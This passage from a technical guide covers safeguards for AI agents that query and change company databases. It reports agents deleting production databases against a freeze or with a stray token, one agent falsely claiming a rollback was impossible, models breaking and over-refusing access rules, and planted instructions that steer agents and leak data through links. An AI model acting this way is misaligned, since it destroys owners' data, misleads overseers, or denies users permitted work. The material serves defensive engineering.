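| Sales assistant | Sales and average salaries | Staff | Untrusted text |
| Manager's analyst | Tickets, North's sales and average salaries | The manager's screen | A way to send data out |

The manager can still ask the analyst whether complaints rose in the weeks when North's sales fell. To share the answer with the head of sales, the manager has to send it personally, so a person reads it first.

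The separation fails if one agent passes free text to another. If a ticket assistant sends its summaries to the sales assistant, the summaries may contain planted instructions. The code between the agents should therefore pass only fixed categories and numbers, such as "late delivery: 14". *Language-Based Agent Control* describes a more flexible arrangement in which the agent that reads untrusted text may still use tools, as long as the labels permit each call.

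The analyst's chat window also has to be kept from leaking data. If it loads images from any website or shows links that the model wrote, an attacker can use planted text to send data out through them. Showing only plain text prevents this. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks, and says vendors usually fixed them by closing the outgoing channel rather than by making the model better at recognising attacks.

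Another compromise is to put fixed labels on whole components. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) label agents, tools and data sources in advance. Their system then blocks forbidden paths between them or asks the user, and they report that no attack succeeded in their tests.

Tracking labels on individual pieces of data makes most sense for an agent that needs all three abilities, such as one that reads a complaint, looks up the delivery and answers the customer. Even then, the company can limit the damage by taking the customer's number from the sign-in token, as in a ready-made query.

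## Letting an agent change data

An agent with the right to change data can do damage while carrying out an honest request, with no planted text involved. Suppose a human resources officer asks the company's assistant to set the salary of employee 12, who works in North, to 58,000. The correct statement is:

```sql
UPDATE employees SET salary = 58000 WHERE emp_id = 12;
```

If the agent leaves out the condition, every employee's salary becomes 58,000. The database permits the update with or without the condition, because a grant covers the kind of change and not how many rows it affects. Row-level security would help a little. If the officer could update only the records of North's staff, the mistake would change only their salaries.

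A faulty SELECT produces one wrong answer, but a faulty UPDATE leaves wrong data in the database after the chat ends, so other people's later queries can also return wrong answers. If an agent wrongly lowers salaries in the Design department, including the director's, the department's average might come out as 58 thousand instead of 60 thousand. That figure looks plausible, so the error could go unnoticed and the next payroll would underpay the director.

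### Databases that agents have deleted

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application for SaaStr, a community for software businesses, with an AI agent from the platform Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the production database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters. But development and production shared one database, and the freeze was only an instruction in the prompt.

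The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin reported in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reports that, when questioned, the agent also said it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. That explanation deserves little weight, because a model's account of its own motives is unreliable and the agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

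Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of the development and production databases. According to Replit, the agent can no longer modify the production database and usually reads from a read-only copy of it.

In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file, according to the founder's account as reported in Ticong's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (2026).

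Railway, which hosted the database, published its own explanation. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. Railway recovered all the data and extended the delay to the API.

Another agent confused production with a scratch database on 28 July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). A developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal project. The agent ran a planning command from Prisma, a database management tool. The command empties and rebuilds a scratch database to work out what needs changing, but the agent gave it the production database's address, and it dropped all 22 tables. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена.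 Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that backups saved only part of the data, though the developer could rebuild much of the rest from other sources.

Fortune (2026) describes a similar mix-up at DataTalks.Club, a site with data courses. After a setup mistake on a new laptop, an agent deleted the live site and its database instead of some duplicates. The owner later restored the database, according to *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata).

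Different controls would have limited these losses:

| Case | Control |
|---|---|
| SaaStr on Replit | A separate development database, and no production password within the agent's reach |
| PocketOS | A token limited to the task, and a delay before any deletion |
| The personal project | Access to a test database only |
| DataTalks.Club | Credentials that could not delete the live site |

A limit on how many rows an agent can change would not have protected PocketOS or DataTalks.Club, because those agents deleted the storage or servers that the database ran on. All four cases involved coding agents with very broad access, so they don't show how often an agent with a narrow database role makes a damaging change.

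### Withholding or narrowing the right to write

The surest control is to grant the agent no write rights, since it needs none to answer the North manager's questions. The database role has to enforce this, because read-only filters have often failed and MAP's process ceilings miss functions that change data. If the agent runs under the manager's identity and the manager can correct sales records, the task grant should leave out that right.

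For the officer's assistant, the company could write and review a procedure that changes one salary. It would take an employee number and a new salary, check that the signed-in person may make the change, and update one row. The agent's role could run the procedure but not update the table directly, so the agent could not omit the condition.

The agent could still pick the wrong employee, enter a salary of 580,000, or call the procedure once for each person in the company. The procedure should therefore reject implausible raises and limit how many salaries one user can change in a day. As with ready-made queries, a developer has to add support for each new kind of change.

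### Trial runs and row limits

If the agent has to write its own UPDATE statements, the program that runs them can try each one inside a transaction:

1. The program begins a transaction and runs the agent's statement.
2. The database reports how many rows the statement changed.
3. If the number matches what the program expects, the program commits the transaction, which makes the change permanent.
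4. Otherwise, it rolls the transaction back and the old salaries remain.

A program can do a trial run of an agent's update inside a transaction, count the rows it changes, and then roll it back. In a company of 40 people, a faulty update meant to change one employee's row might change all 40. The program must accept only a single statement from the agent, or the agent's SQL could commit the transaction itself. It also has to refuse some commands entirely. In MySQL, for instance, dropping a table commits immediately, so a trial run would permanently delete the table.

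The expected number of changed rows should come from the officer's request, for example through a form for changing one salary. If the agent supplies the number, the check catches a forgotten condition but not a planted instruction, because a misled agent can change the expected number from 1 to 40 to match its query.

A maximum still helps when nobody can say exactly how many rows a task should change. A limit of five rows per task blocks a faulty update that would change more than that, but it also blocks legitimate large updates such as an annual pay rise. The limit has to cover the whole task, because an agent could otherwise change 40 rows in eight batches of five.

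Prisma 8 offers a cruder check that rejects any UPDATE or DELETE without a condition (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). It would stop the example statement, but it would allow a statement that changes everyone whose salary is above zero, which has a condition and reaches the same 40 rows.

Counting the rows an agent changes does not catch some mistakes. If the agent changes employee 21 instead of employee 12, the count is still one. The count also leaves out changes made by triggers, which are procedures that the database runs automatically when certain data change.

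### Working on a copy

An agent can make larger changes on a copy of the database, where mistakes do little harm. A database branch is a copy that shares its unchanged data with the original, so it is quick to create. Neon's *Replit App History* describes how Replit uses branches to save code and data together, so a user can return to an earlier version of both.

Replit also lets users test an application on a migrated copy of the production database. It flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. But Replit does not transfer triggers, functions or grants from the development database when it publishes an application, so an update that worked in development may have different effects in production.

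A copy of the employees table contains real salaries, so it needs the same read restrictions as the original. The agent also must not hold the password for the original. In the July 2026 case, the tool had a separate place to enter the address of a disposable database, but the agent entered the production database's address there.

Applying the agent's change to production also takes care. If the company replaced the production table with the agent's copy, it would lose every change people had made since the table was copied. Running the tested statement again on production avoids this, but the statement may now affect different rows than it did on the copy.

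### What a person approves

Before a change becomes permanent, the program can prompt the officer to approve it. The agent's description, "Set employee 12's salary to 58,000", is a poor basis for the decision because the SQL may lack the condition that limits the change to employee 12. The officer should see the employees, old salaries and new salaries that the program recorded in a trial run, since a mistaken change to 40 employees would be hard to overlook in that list.

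A person can read a command accurately and still misjudge its effect. Someone asked to approve Prisma's planning command would have seen a request to compare two versions of a database's structure. Prisma 8 no longer uses a scratch database for this comparison. Madden also criticises older options that accepted whatever data loss a command might cause, and error messages that showed a blocked agent which option would get around the block. In Prisma 8, consent to a structural update covers only the listed operations. Madden works on Prisma and so is not an independent source, but approving a specific list of operations is clearly safer than approving any data loss that might result.

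Data can also change while the officer is deciding. Suppose the officer approves a 10% raise for everyone in North after seeing 15 names. If a colleague moves someone to North before the statement runs, 16 people get the raise. If the program loses its connection after committing the statement and runs it again, everyone gets the raise twice, for a total increase of 21%.

Holding the transaction open until the officer answers would keep the affected rows fixed, but nobody else could change them in the meantime. For a single salary, the program can instead put the old value into the statement:

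```sql
UPDATE employees SET salary = 58000
WHERE emp_id = 12 AND salary = 54000;
```

If somebody has changed the salary since the officer saw it, this statement changes no rows and the program prompts the officer again. The statement does not detect changes to other data, such as a new note that employee 12 has resigned.

### Comparing the result with the approval

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, published in September, built a program called EffectMatch that checks what a statement actually did. On PostgreSQL it works as follows:

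1. The application specifies the changes it will accept, based on the request, the current data and the business rules. The agent does not write this specification.
2. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current state of the task and to one execution, so nobody can reuse it.
3. It checks that it can observe or block every route by which the statement could have a lasting effect. If it finds a route it cannot classify, it stops.
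4. It locks the relevant tables, runs the statement in a transaction and records all changes, including those made by triggers.
5. If A is the collection of approved changes and E the collection of actual ones, it commits only when E = A. Otherwise, it rolls everything back.
6. It saves the decision, and later steps of the task start only if the saved record confirms success.

In the paper's running example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and a database trigger also adds a notification. The statement succeeds, but EffectMatch undoes both changes because only the invoice update was approved.

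The researchers compared three methods on 206 simulated shopping, customer service and travel tasks, running each three times. They also repeated the runs with a write left out or duplicated. One method, "stop on error", discards the changes if any tool reports an error.

| Result, out of 618 runs | No check | Stop on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs saved | 618 | 597 | 618 |
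| Wrong results saved after a missing write | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved after a duplicate write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

For these tasks, EffectMatch used the saved results of earlier correct runs as the approved outcome. A company has no earlier correct runs for a new request, so a smaller test of 12 tasks is more relevant. In that test, the researchers worked out the approved outcome beforehand from the request, the data and the rules. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 wrong ones.

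Another test shows why approving a statement's text alone is insufficient. It used 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, each with one harmless case and one with a hidden harmful effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the approver, let 8 of the harmless cases through and held back 30. It necessarily made the same decisions on the matching harmful cases. A more capable reviewer would face the same limit, because the information that separates the two cases does not exist until the statement runs.

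Checking possible routes raised the median time for a small PostgreSQL operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds, which a user would not notice. Specifying the outcome is a larger burden. It is easy for "set one salary to 58,000" but hard for "clean up the duplicate customers", because deciding which rows should change is the task itself. Locking whole tables could also slow down a busy database.

### Tasks with several steps

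A task may combine database changes with files, commands and messages, each of which looks harmless alone. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) treats the whole task as one transaction. The system it describes applies file changes to a temporary version that only the agent sees, called shadow state, and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results influenced each step.

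At the end, Cordon checks everything together, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards both. If a person has to approve something, the approval covers one object, one action and one destination for a limited time, so permission to email a summary to the head of sales does not cover a second email tomorrow.

The researchers built 45 risky tasks, such as writing to a sensitive file through a routine command. An agent without protection completed the harmful action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. In one task, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted far too many files. Cordon counted the pending deletions and cancelled them.

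Chen and colleagues designed these tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar risks. On ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. When the researchers approved every risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

Undoing a failed step took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. A standard restore command in Git, a version control system for code, left a median of 73 differences and failed all 15. These figures are for files, so for the salary update a company would still need the database's own transaction, with Cordon or something similar to hold back the related messages.

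### Effects that no rollback undoes

Suppose the faulty update also makes another program email all 40 employees about their new salary. A rollback restores the salaries but cannot recall the emails. The program should therefore store outgoing messages in a table as part of the same transaction, so that a rollback removes them too, and send them only after the commit.

This doesn't help if the officer approves a wrong change and the messages go out. The company can send a correction, or ask for the money back after a wrong payment, but each is a new action that needs its own approval.

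If another company's system receives a payment request but its reply gets lost, the agent cannot determine whether the payment went through, and sending the request again may pay twice. A common remedy is to give each request a unique number so that the receiving system can ignore a repeat. If the outcome remains unclear, EffectMatch records it as unknown and blocks both an automatic retry and the steps that depend on the payment, so someone has to find out what happened.

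### Recovery from backup

Backups limit the damage when every earlier control has failed, provided that the agent cannot delete them. In the PocketOS case, deleting the database also made its backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway now delays deleting backups too, and keeps separate copies at another site. A company should also practice restoring its backups so that it knows how. Lemkin nearly gave up on the data because the agent said recovery was impossible.

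After a faulty update, it is often better to copy the old values back from a backup than to restore the whole database. If the agent overwrites the salaries at 10:00 and the officer notices at 16:00, returning the whole database to 09:59 also discards six hours of sales and tickets. The alternative is to restore the backup to a separate database and copy back only the old salaries, after checking for legitimate changes made since. A table that records each salary's previous value makes this easier.

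The backup also has to predate the mistake. Railway's 48-hour delay is long enough for a missing database, which users notice within minutes. Forty plausible but wrong salaries may go unnoticed until payday, and if the company keeps only a week of backups, all of them could contain the mistake by then.

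## Helping the model write permitted queries

Suppose the database enforces the North manager's whole policy, with a column grant that leaves out salaries and a view, `department_salaries`, that contains the averages. The manager asks, "What is the average salary in Design?" The agent writes the obvious query:

```sql
SELECT AVG(salary) FROM employees WHERE department = 'Design';
```

PostgreSQL rejects the agent's query because the manager's role cannot read the salary column. This protects the salaries but leaves the manager without an answer. The agent may reword the query and fail again, tell the manager that the figure is confidential, or report a different number that it can access. A query on the view would have returned 60 thousand.

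Teaching the model the access rules makes a protected database more useful but no safer, because the database has to enforce its grants and row rules even when the model doesn't follow them.

Failed attempts also waste time and money. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026) simulated two agents on 2,000 requests, with up to three retries. One wrote SQL straight away and made 5,168 calls to the model, 3,168 of them wasted on forbidden requests. The other checked the user's permissions first and wasted 734 calls, and its average response took 0.5 seconds instead of 4.4. But the second agent's figures would look just as good if it had also refused questions it was allowed to answer, so a fair test has to count wrongful refusals as well as attempts at forbidden requests.

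### How often models break rules they have been given

The simplest method is to put the user's permissions in the prompt. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, measured how well models then follow them. They started from three public collections of questions with reference SQL: Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, which also includes requests to change data. They added access rules as follows:

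1. A language model read each database's structure, inferred what kind of organisation would use it, and proposed roles with permissions for particular columns and operations.
2. Automatic checks rejected sets of roles that were too similar, too strict or too permissive. Four people with database expertise then reviewed the roles for each database, and at least three had to approve them.
3. A program added two or three administrators per database, with broad but incomplete access chosen at random.
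4. A parser listed the columns and operations in each reference query. If the role had permission for all of them, the expected response was SQL. Otherwise, it was a refusal.

The result was 21,502 cases from 53 databases. In each test, the model received the question, the database structure, the role and its permissions, and either wrote a query or refused. Fei and Yang sorted the responses into six classes:

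| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Correct | The model wrote a permitted query with the right result |
| Wrong | The model wrote a permitted query with a wrong result |
| Proper refusal | The model refused a request that it should refuse |
| Over-refusal | The model refused a request that it should answer |
| Violation correct | The query gave the right result, but the model should have refused, or the query broke the role's rules |
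| Violation wrong | As above, but with a wrong result |

The violation rate is the share of all cases in the last two classes:

| | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B, a small model trained for SQL | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| Cases that call for a refusal | 47% | 65% | 76% |

Snowflake-R1-7B's violation rates are close to or above the share of cases that call for a refusal, so it hardly ever refused. GPT-5's violation rates rise partly because the harder collections contain more of these cases. If all its violations occurred in cases that called for a refusal, it mishandled about 6% of those cases in Spider, 16% in BIRD and 23% in LiveSQLBench. Violations were also more common when the reference query needed more joins.

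Needless refusals were rarer in most of these tests. GPT-5 refused a question it should have answered in 2.0% of Spider cases. But in an additional test with rules about rows, such as a limit to one region, GPT-5 did so in 9.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 9.9%. That test had only 298 cases, but the North manager's main restriction is also a rule about rows.

### Why a violation is not always a leak

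Fei and Yang count some queries as violations even though they use only permitted columns, because they expected the model to refuse. On BIRD, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations in each round of 1,534 questions, and about 126 of them were of this kind. A database would run these queries without returning any forbidden data.

Permitted queries can still mislead. Suppose the manager asks who earns the most in Design, and the agent, without access to salaries, returns the person with the highest sales. Unless the agent explains the substitution, the manager will think that person has the highest salary. Snowflake-R1-7B made a similar mistake when asked to mark some audits as overdue. Its reasoning correctly identified the request as an update, which the role could not make, but its final query only read the audit records.

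Sometimes it is debatable whether the agent should be expected to refuse. Fei and Yang treat the reference query as a complete description of what a question needs. By that standard, if the reference query for the manager's question about average salaries reads the salary column, the agent should refuse, and it would be marked down for finding the answer in `department_salaries`.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, and current models may well follow such rules better, but there is little newer evidence. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports improving a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the Spider cases by repeatedly revising the software around it, such as its prompts and tools, and training it on its own successful runs.

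Their measure was the share of permitted questions that the model answered correctly and within the rules. It leaves out requests that a model should refuse, so a higher score doesn't show that a model has learned when to refuse. In Fei and Yang's tests, Snowflake-R1-7B refused almost nothing but scored 76.3%, while GPT-5 scored 67.6%.

### What happens when the prompt leaves out forbidden columns

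A company might expect a model to stop requesting salaries if the prompt never mentions a salary column. Fei and Yang tested this on BIRD by describing only the columns that the role could use. The violation rate fell for four models but more than doubled for GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the five:

| Model | All columns described | Only permitted columns described |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 65.1% | 55.3% |
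| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.2% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 49.9% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.7% | 26.8% |

When the prompt left out the forbidden columns, GPT-5-mini had less information showing that a question was off limits. The number of times it should have refused but instead wrote a query using only permitted columns rose from about 126 to 266 per round. It also guessed the names of forbidden columns more often. About 144 queries per round used a real column that the prompt had not described, up from 69 when the prompt described every column.

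Leaving the rule out altogether is worse. In a test in *GROUND*, models received exact definitions of a company's business figures, but not the rule about which dealers' data the user could see. Their queries broke that rule on 35–47% of the questions. If the database adds the missing condition itself, nothing leaks, but the agent may still mistake a regional total for the company-wide total.

So the prompt should state what the user cannot get as well as what the user can. For the manager, it could include these notes:

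```text
sales: contains only the North region's sales.
  Never describe a total from this table as a company total.
employees: emp_id, name, department, region.
department_salaries: the average salary in each department.
Individual salaries are not available to this user.
  If a question needs them, say so and do not estimate them.
```

The last note reveals only that the company stores salaries, which everyone already knows. A similar note about a table named `planned_layoffs` would be a mistake, because the name alone reveals the secret. For such a table, the company has to accept that the agent will sometimes look for data without knowing it is off limits.

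### Training and examples

Fei and Yang also trained two open models on Spider questions with roles, then tested whether the improvement carried over to the other collections. Violations fell there too, but the models refused far too many permitted questions:

| Model and collection | Violations | Over-refusals | Permitted questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-SQLCoder 8B, Spider | 50.4% → 5.6% | 0% → 20.4% | 60.5% → 45.2% |
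| Qwen2.5 14B, Spider | 36.9% → 4.3% | 0.5% → 19.9% | 68.7% → 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, BIRD | 56.2% → 9.1% | 0.1% → 12.1% | 45.1% → 31.6% |

Over-refusals are reported as a share of all cases, including those where the model was right to refuse. After training, SQLCoder refused roughly two in five of the Spider questions it should have answered. On LiveSQLBench, the trained Qwen model answered 3.5% of the permitted questions correctly, down from about 10.5%. Such a model would cause few database errors, but the manager would soon stop using the model.

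Examples in the prompt take less work to try. Fei and Yang added two, four or six examples, half showing permitted questions with their SQL and half showing refusals, and tested the models on LiveSQLBench. On a score that combines violations and over-refusals, Gemma 3 27B rose from 32% to 36%, DeepSeek V3.2 Coder lost almost six points at one setting, and GPT-5-mini barely changed. Examples are worth testing with the model a company uses, but there is no reason to expect much improvement.

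### A second model that checks the query

*Role-Conditioned Refusals*, which first appeared in October 2025, compares two arrangements. In one, a single model reads the permissions and either writes SQL or refuses. In the other, a generator writes SQL without being given the permissions, and a separate verifier then checks the query against the permissions and allows or rejects it.

Klisura and colleagues scored refusals by combining two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of refusals that were right, and recall, R, is the share of forbidden requests that the system refused. The combined score is

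$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Without examples in the prompt, the verifier raised this score for every model:

| Model writing the SQL | Spider, single model | Spider, with verifier | BIRD, single model | BIRD, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
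| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

Even the systems with better scores make many mistakes. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the system let through about 14% of the forbidden requests on Spider. On BIRD it let through only 5%, but more than a fifth of its refusals were wrong. When the prompts contained examples, GPT-4o-mini did better alone than with a verifier.

The gain also depends heavily on which model checks the queries. Mistral's large improvement on Spider mostly disappears when Mistral checks its own queries, according to the preprint of the same paper (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025). Its score drops from 0.874 to 0.661, and about half of its refusals are wrong. Adding a stronger model seems to have helped more than splitting the work in two.

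Every arrangement performed worse with long policies. The preprint groups BIRD's policies by length, with group averages ranging from about 2,700 to 22,700 characters. With GPT-4o-mini as generator and verifier, the share of forbidden requests that got through rose from 5.5% with short policies to 33.0% with long ones. The long policies contained permissions for many users and tables. A company can shorten them by giving the model only the current user's permissions, although the preprint did not test this.

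Some of Mistral's replies began with "Access Denied" but still included a query. Software that extracts and runs any SQL in a reply would execute that query, so it should check for a refusal first.

The database makes the same decisions as a verifier about which columns a role can read, but without these errors. A verifier is more useful for explaining a problem to the generator. In one example from the preprint, a user who could see employee and department names but not salaries requested average salaries. The single model wrote the query, while the verifier rejected it and identified the salary column as the reason. But at the example company, a refusal would be wrong because the manager is allowed to see averages.

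### Rules about how a query uses a column

Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, give each column one of four policies. These determine whether a query may return the column, match rows on it in a join, use it in a condition, or pass it to an aggregate:

| Policy | Return it | Join on it | Use it in a condition | Count, add up or average it |
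|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ConditionOnly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AggregateOnly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden | No | No | No | No |

The additional policies make many more questions answerable. In the researchers' version of BIRD, 53.7% of the reference queries complied with the four policies. If every column had to be either public or hidden, only 11.9% would have been permitted.

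Their system, PCC-SQL, enforces these policies while the model is writing. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and software uses the scores to pick one. PCC-SQL changes the scores before that choice. If u is the use that a column would have at the current point in the query, the permitted columns are

$$\text{Allowed} = \{\, c \in \text{Scope} : \text{the policy of } c \text{ permits } u \,\}$$

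where Scope contains the columns of the tables that the query can refer to at that point. Suppose salary is AggregateOnly and the other columns of the employees table are Public. For the question about Design's average salary, PCC-SQL works like this:

1. The model has written `SELECT`. PCC-SQL examines the text so far and determines that a column in this position would be part of the result.
2. It sets the scores of tokens that would lead to a forbidden column name to minus infinity. The model cannot choose `salary`, but it can still choose `department` or `AVG`.
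3. The model writes `AVG(`. A column here would be averaged, so `salary` is available again, and the model chooses it.
4. After `WHERE`, a column would be part of a condition. PCC-SQL blocks `salary` and leaves `department` available.
5. If no permitted column remains at some point, PCC-SQL discards the query and returns a refusal.

Miyamoto and colleagues compared PCC-SQL with other methods on 1,034 Spider questions. Leakage is the share of all responses that break a column's policy, and coverage is the share that obey the policies and run without an error. The table's last column covers only questions whose reference query was permitted.

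| Method | Leakage | Coverage | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, policies in the prompt | 30.7% | 50.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 7B, up to three retries with feedback | 0.4% | 50.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, with itself as verifier | 13.0% | 28.1% | 34.5% |
| Qwen 7B, PCC-SQL | 0% | 88.7% | 47.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, up to three retries with feedback | 0.5% | 68.4% | 76.9% |

PCC-SQL had no leakage with any of the three open models tested, and its best coverage was 88.7%. It used at most 10% more tokens than a plain prompt. But coverage includes every permitted query that runs, even if its result is wrong. On BIRD, PCC-SQL's best share of correct results was 18.2%, compared with 46.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with retries.

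Much of the high coverage comes from requests whose reference query broke a policy. With PCC-SQL, Qwen 7B wrote a permitted query for 88.0% of them, compared with 3.1% with retries. For example, if the manager requests the salary of everyone in Design, the model might return the average instead. Miyamoto and colleagues count this as a success, while Fei and Yang would count it as a violation because they expected a refusal. Neither score accounts for how the agent presents the result to the manager. The average is a useful reply if the agent explains that individual salaries are unavailable, but a refusal would be better if the agent presents the average as what the manager requested.

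PCC-SQL also has narrower limits than an ordinary database rule:

- It does not support queries that begin with WITH, combine results with UNION, or use CASE expressions or window functions (calculations across related rows). About 92% of the reference queries in Spider and BIRD avoid these features.
- It judges each query separately and does not count people. An average over one employee passes, and a ConditionOnly column still allows the yes-or-no questions that reveal a salary step by step.
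- It has to change the model's token scores, so the researchers could not use it with the Claude models, which they reached through a provider's interface.

A program generated the policies in these tests from column names and from how the reference queries used each column, so the policies may not resemble a real company's rules. Like Passant, PCC-SQL does not stop an agent that can reach the database another way. If the database already blocks forbidden columns, accuracy matters more than PCC-SQL's perfect leakage score, and a stronger model with good error messages seems the better choice.

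### Error messages that help without revealing the schema

For retries, Miyamoto and colleagues gave the model feedback that listed each column involved in a violation, its policy and how the query used it. They then repeated the rules and told the model to rewrite the query, or to refuse if no permitted query could answer the question.

How much the feedback helped depended on the model. Qwen 7B's leakage almost disappeared, but its coverage stayed at about 50%, so the feedback rarely turned a forbidden query into a permitted one. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 58.2% to 68.4%. Qwen 7B's leakage was 0.7% after one retry and 0.4% after three, and seven more retries did not reduce it further. A company can therefore set a low limit on retries and still get most of the benefit.

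*GROUND*, which allows up to three revisions, produced no violations of its filter and row rules with any of the four models tested. The same checks produced both the feedback and the score, which makes this result less impressive. The whole method used about five times as many tokens as a plain prompt and took 1.3 times as long. It did not reliably get models to recognise when a question used an undefined business figure, a problem that a list of broken rules cannot settle.

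Detailed error messages can reveal the structure of the database. If a missing column produces "does not exist" and a forbidden one produces "permission denied", an agent can discover hidden columns by trying names. GPT-5-mini's guesses on BIRD show that guessing a real column name doesn't take much luck.

The program that passes errors to the agent can prevent this by writing each message using only the agent's query and the list of things that the user may see. The message is then the same whether or not a hidden column exists. Simulatable auditing relies on the same idea to keep refusals from revealing data. For the North manager, the messages could be:

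| Name in the query | Does it exist? | Message |
|---|---|---|
| `salary` | Yes, but the manager can't read it | No column "salary" is available. For averages, use department_salaries. |
| `bonus` | No | No column "bonus" is available. |
| `planned_layoffs` | Yes, but its name is secret | No table "planned_layoffs" is available. |

The first message suggests a view that the manager is allowed to use, so the suggestion reveals nothing new. But the agent must not have another way to look up secret names. By default, PostgreSQL lets every role read the system catalogues, which list all tables and columns in the database, so a table with a secret name belongs in a separate database.

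*From Denial to Detour* (2026) warns that hints meant to help an agent recover from a fault can help it bypass a denial. The program should therefore suggest only alternatives that someone has approved for that user. If there are none, the message should tell the agent to stop trying and inform the user. When the manager asks what the director of Design earns, a good reply is that individual salaries are not available, but the department's average is 60 thousand.

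## Testing and monitoring the controls

A company can test its access rules without guessing which queries its agents will write. The tester changes data that a user is not allowed to see, then checks that the answers the user receives stay the same.

### The changed-data test

The tester makes two copies of the example database that differ only in South's sales, which total 600,000 in one and 900,000 in the other. The tester then runs the same SQL on both copies as the North manager, over the connection that the agent uses. Every answer must be the same on both, because a difference would let the manager learn something about South. The tester doesn't need to know what the query was for or what the correct answer should be.

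A program has the property Zhang and colleagues call noninterference if its output depends only on inputs the user may access. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (2015) proves that its definition of database confidentiality is equivalent to a form of noninterference.

Two equal answers are not always evidence that a rule works. To find out, the tester also runs each query as someone who may see the changed data, here the head of sales:

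| Query | Head of sales, before and after | North manager, before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of all sales | 1,000,000 and 1,300,000 | 400,000 both times | Pass |
| Total of North's sales | 400,000 both times | 400,000 both times | Uninformative |
| Region that sold the most | South both times | North both times | Uninformative |
| South's total, through a badly written function | 600,000 and 900,000 | 600,000 and 900,000 | Fail |

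Testing the question about the best-selling region requires a different change, such as cutting South's sales to 300,000. The tester should therefore try several changes, including deleting all of South's sales and, separately, reassigning some of them to another employee.

A database that refused every query would also pass this test, so the tester also has to change North's data and check that the manager's answers change with it. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, recommends testing each guarantee with deliberate faults. Here, the tester would switch off the row rule on the sales table and confirm that the test fails.

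The comparison should include error messages and the number of rows. It can ignore row order when the query doesn't specify one. Queries that use random numbers or the current time may return different results without any leak, so it helps to run each query twice on the same copy first.

PostgreSQL samples column values to plan its queries, and *CVE-2025-8713* (2025) reports that users could read some sampled values that a row rule should have hidden. A tester who changes the sales but doesn't rebuild the samples would miss this leak, because both copies would still hold the old samples. The test also misses differences in response time. Espiritu and Cash (2026) used these differences to reconstruct entire hidden records in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*.

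### The exception for permitted averages

The manager is allowed to see the average salary in Design. If the tester raises the director's salary from 88 to 98 thousand, the average rises from 60 to 62 thousand, so the manager's answer changes even though no rule has failed.

The tester can fix this by changing the salaries while keeping every figure the manager may see the same. For example, the tester can lower the director's salary to 78 thousand and raise the lowest salary from 50 thousand to 60 thousand. The total is still 300 thousand and the average is still 60 thousand, so any change in the manager's answers is a leak.

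Sometimes a tester can't change a secret without also changing a permitted figure. For example, if the company published Design's average salary both with and without the director, any new salary for the director would alter at least one of the two averages. The policy itself is then at fault, even if the database enforces it perfectly.

### Where the test queries come from

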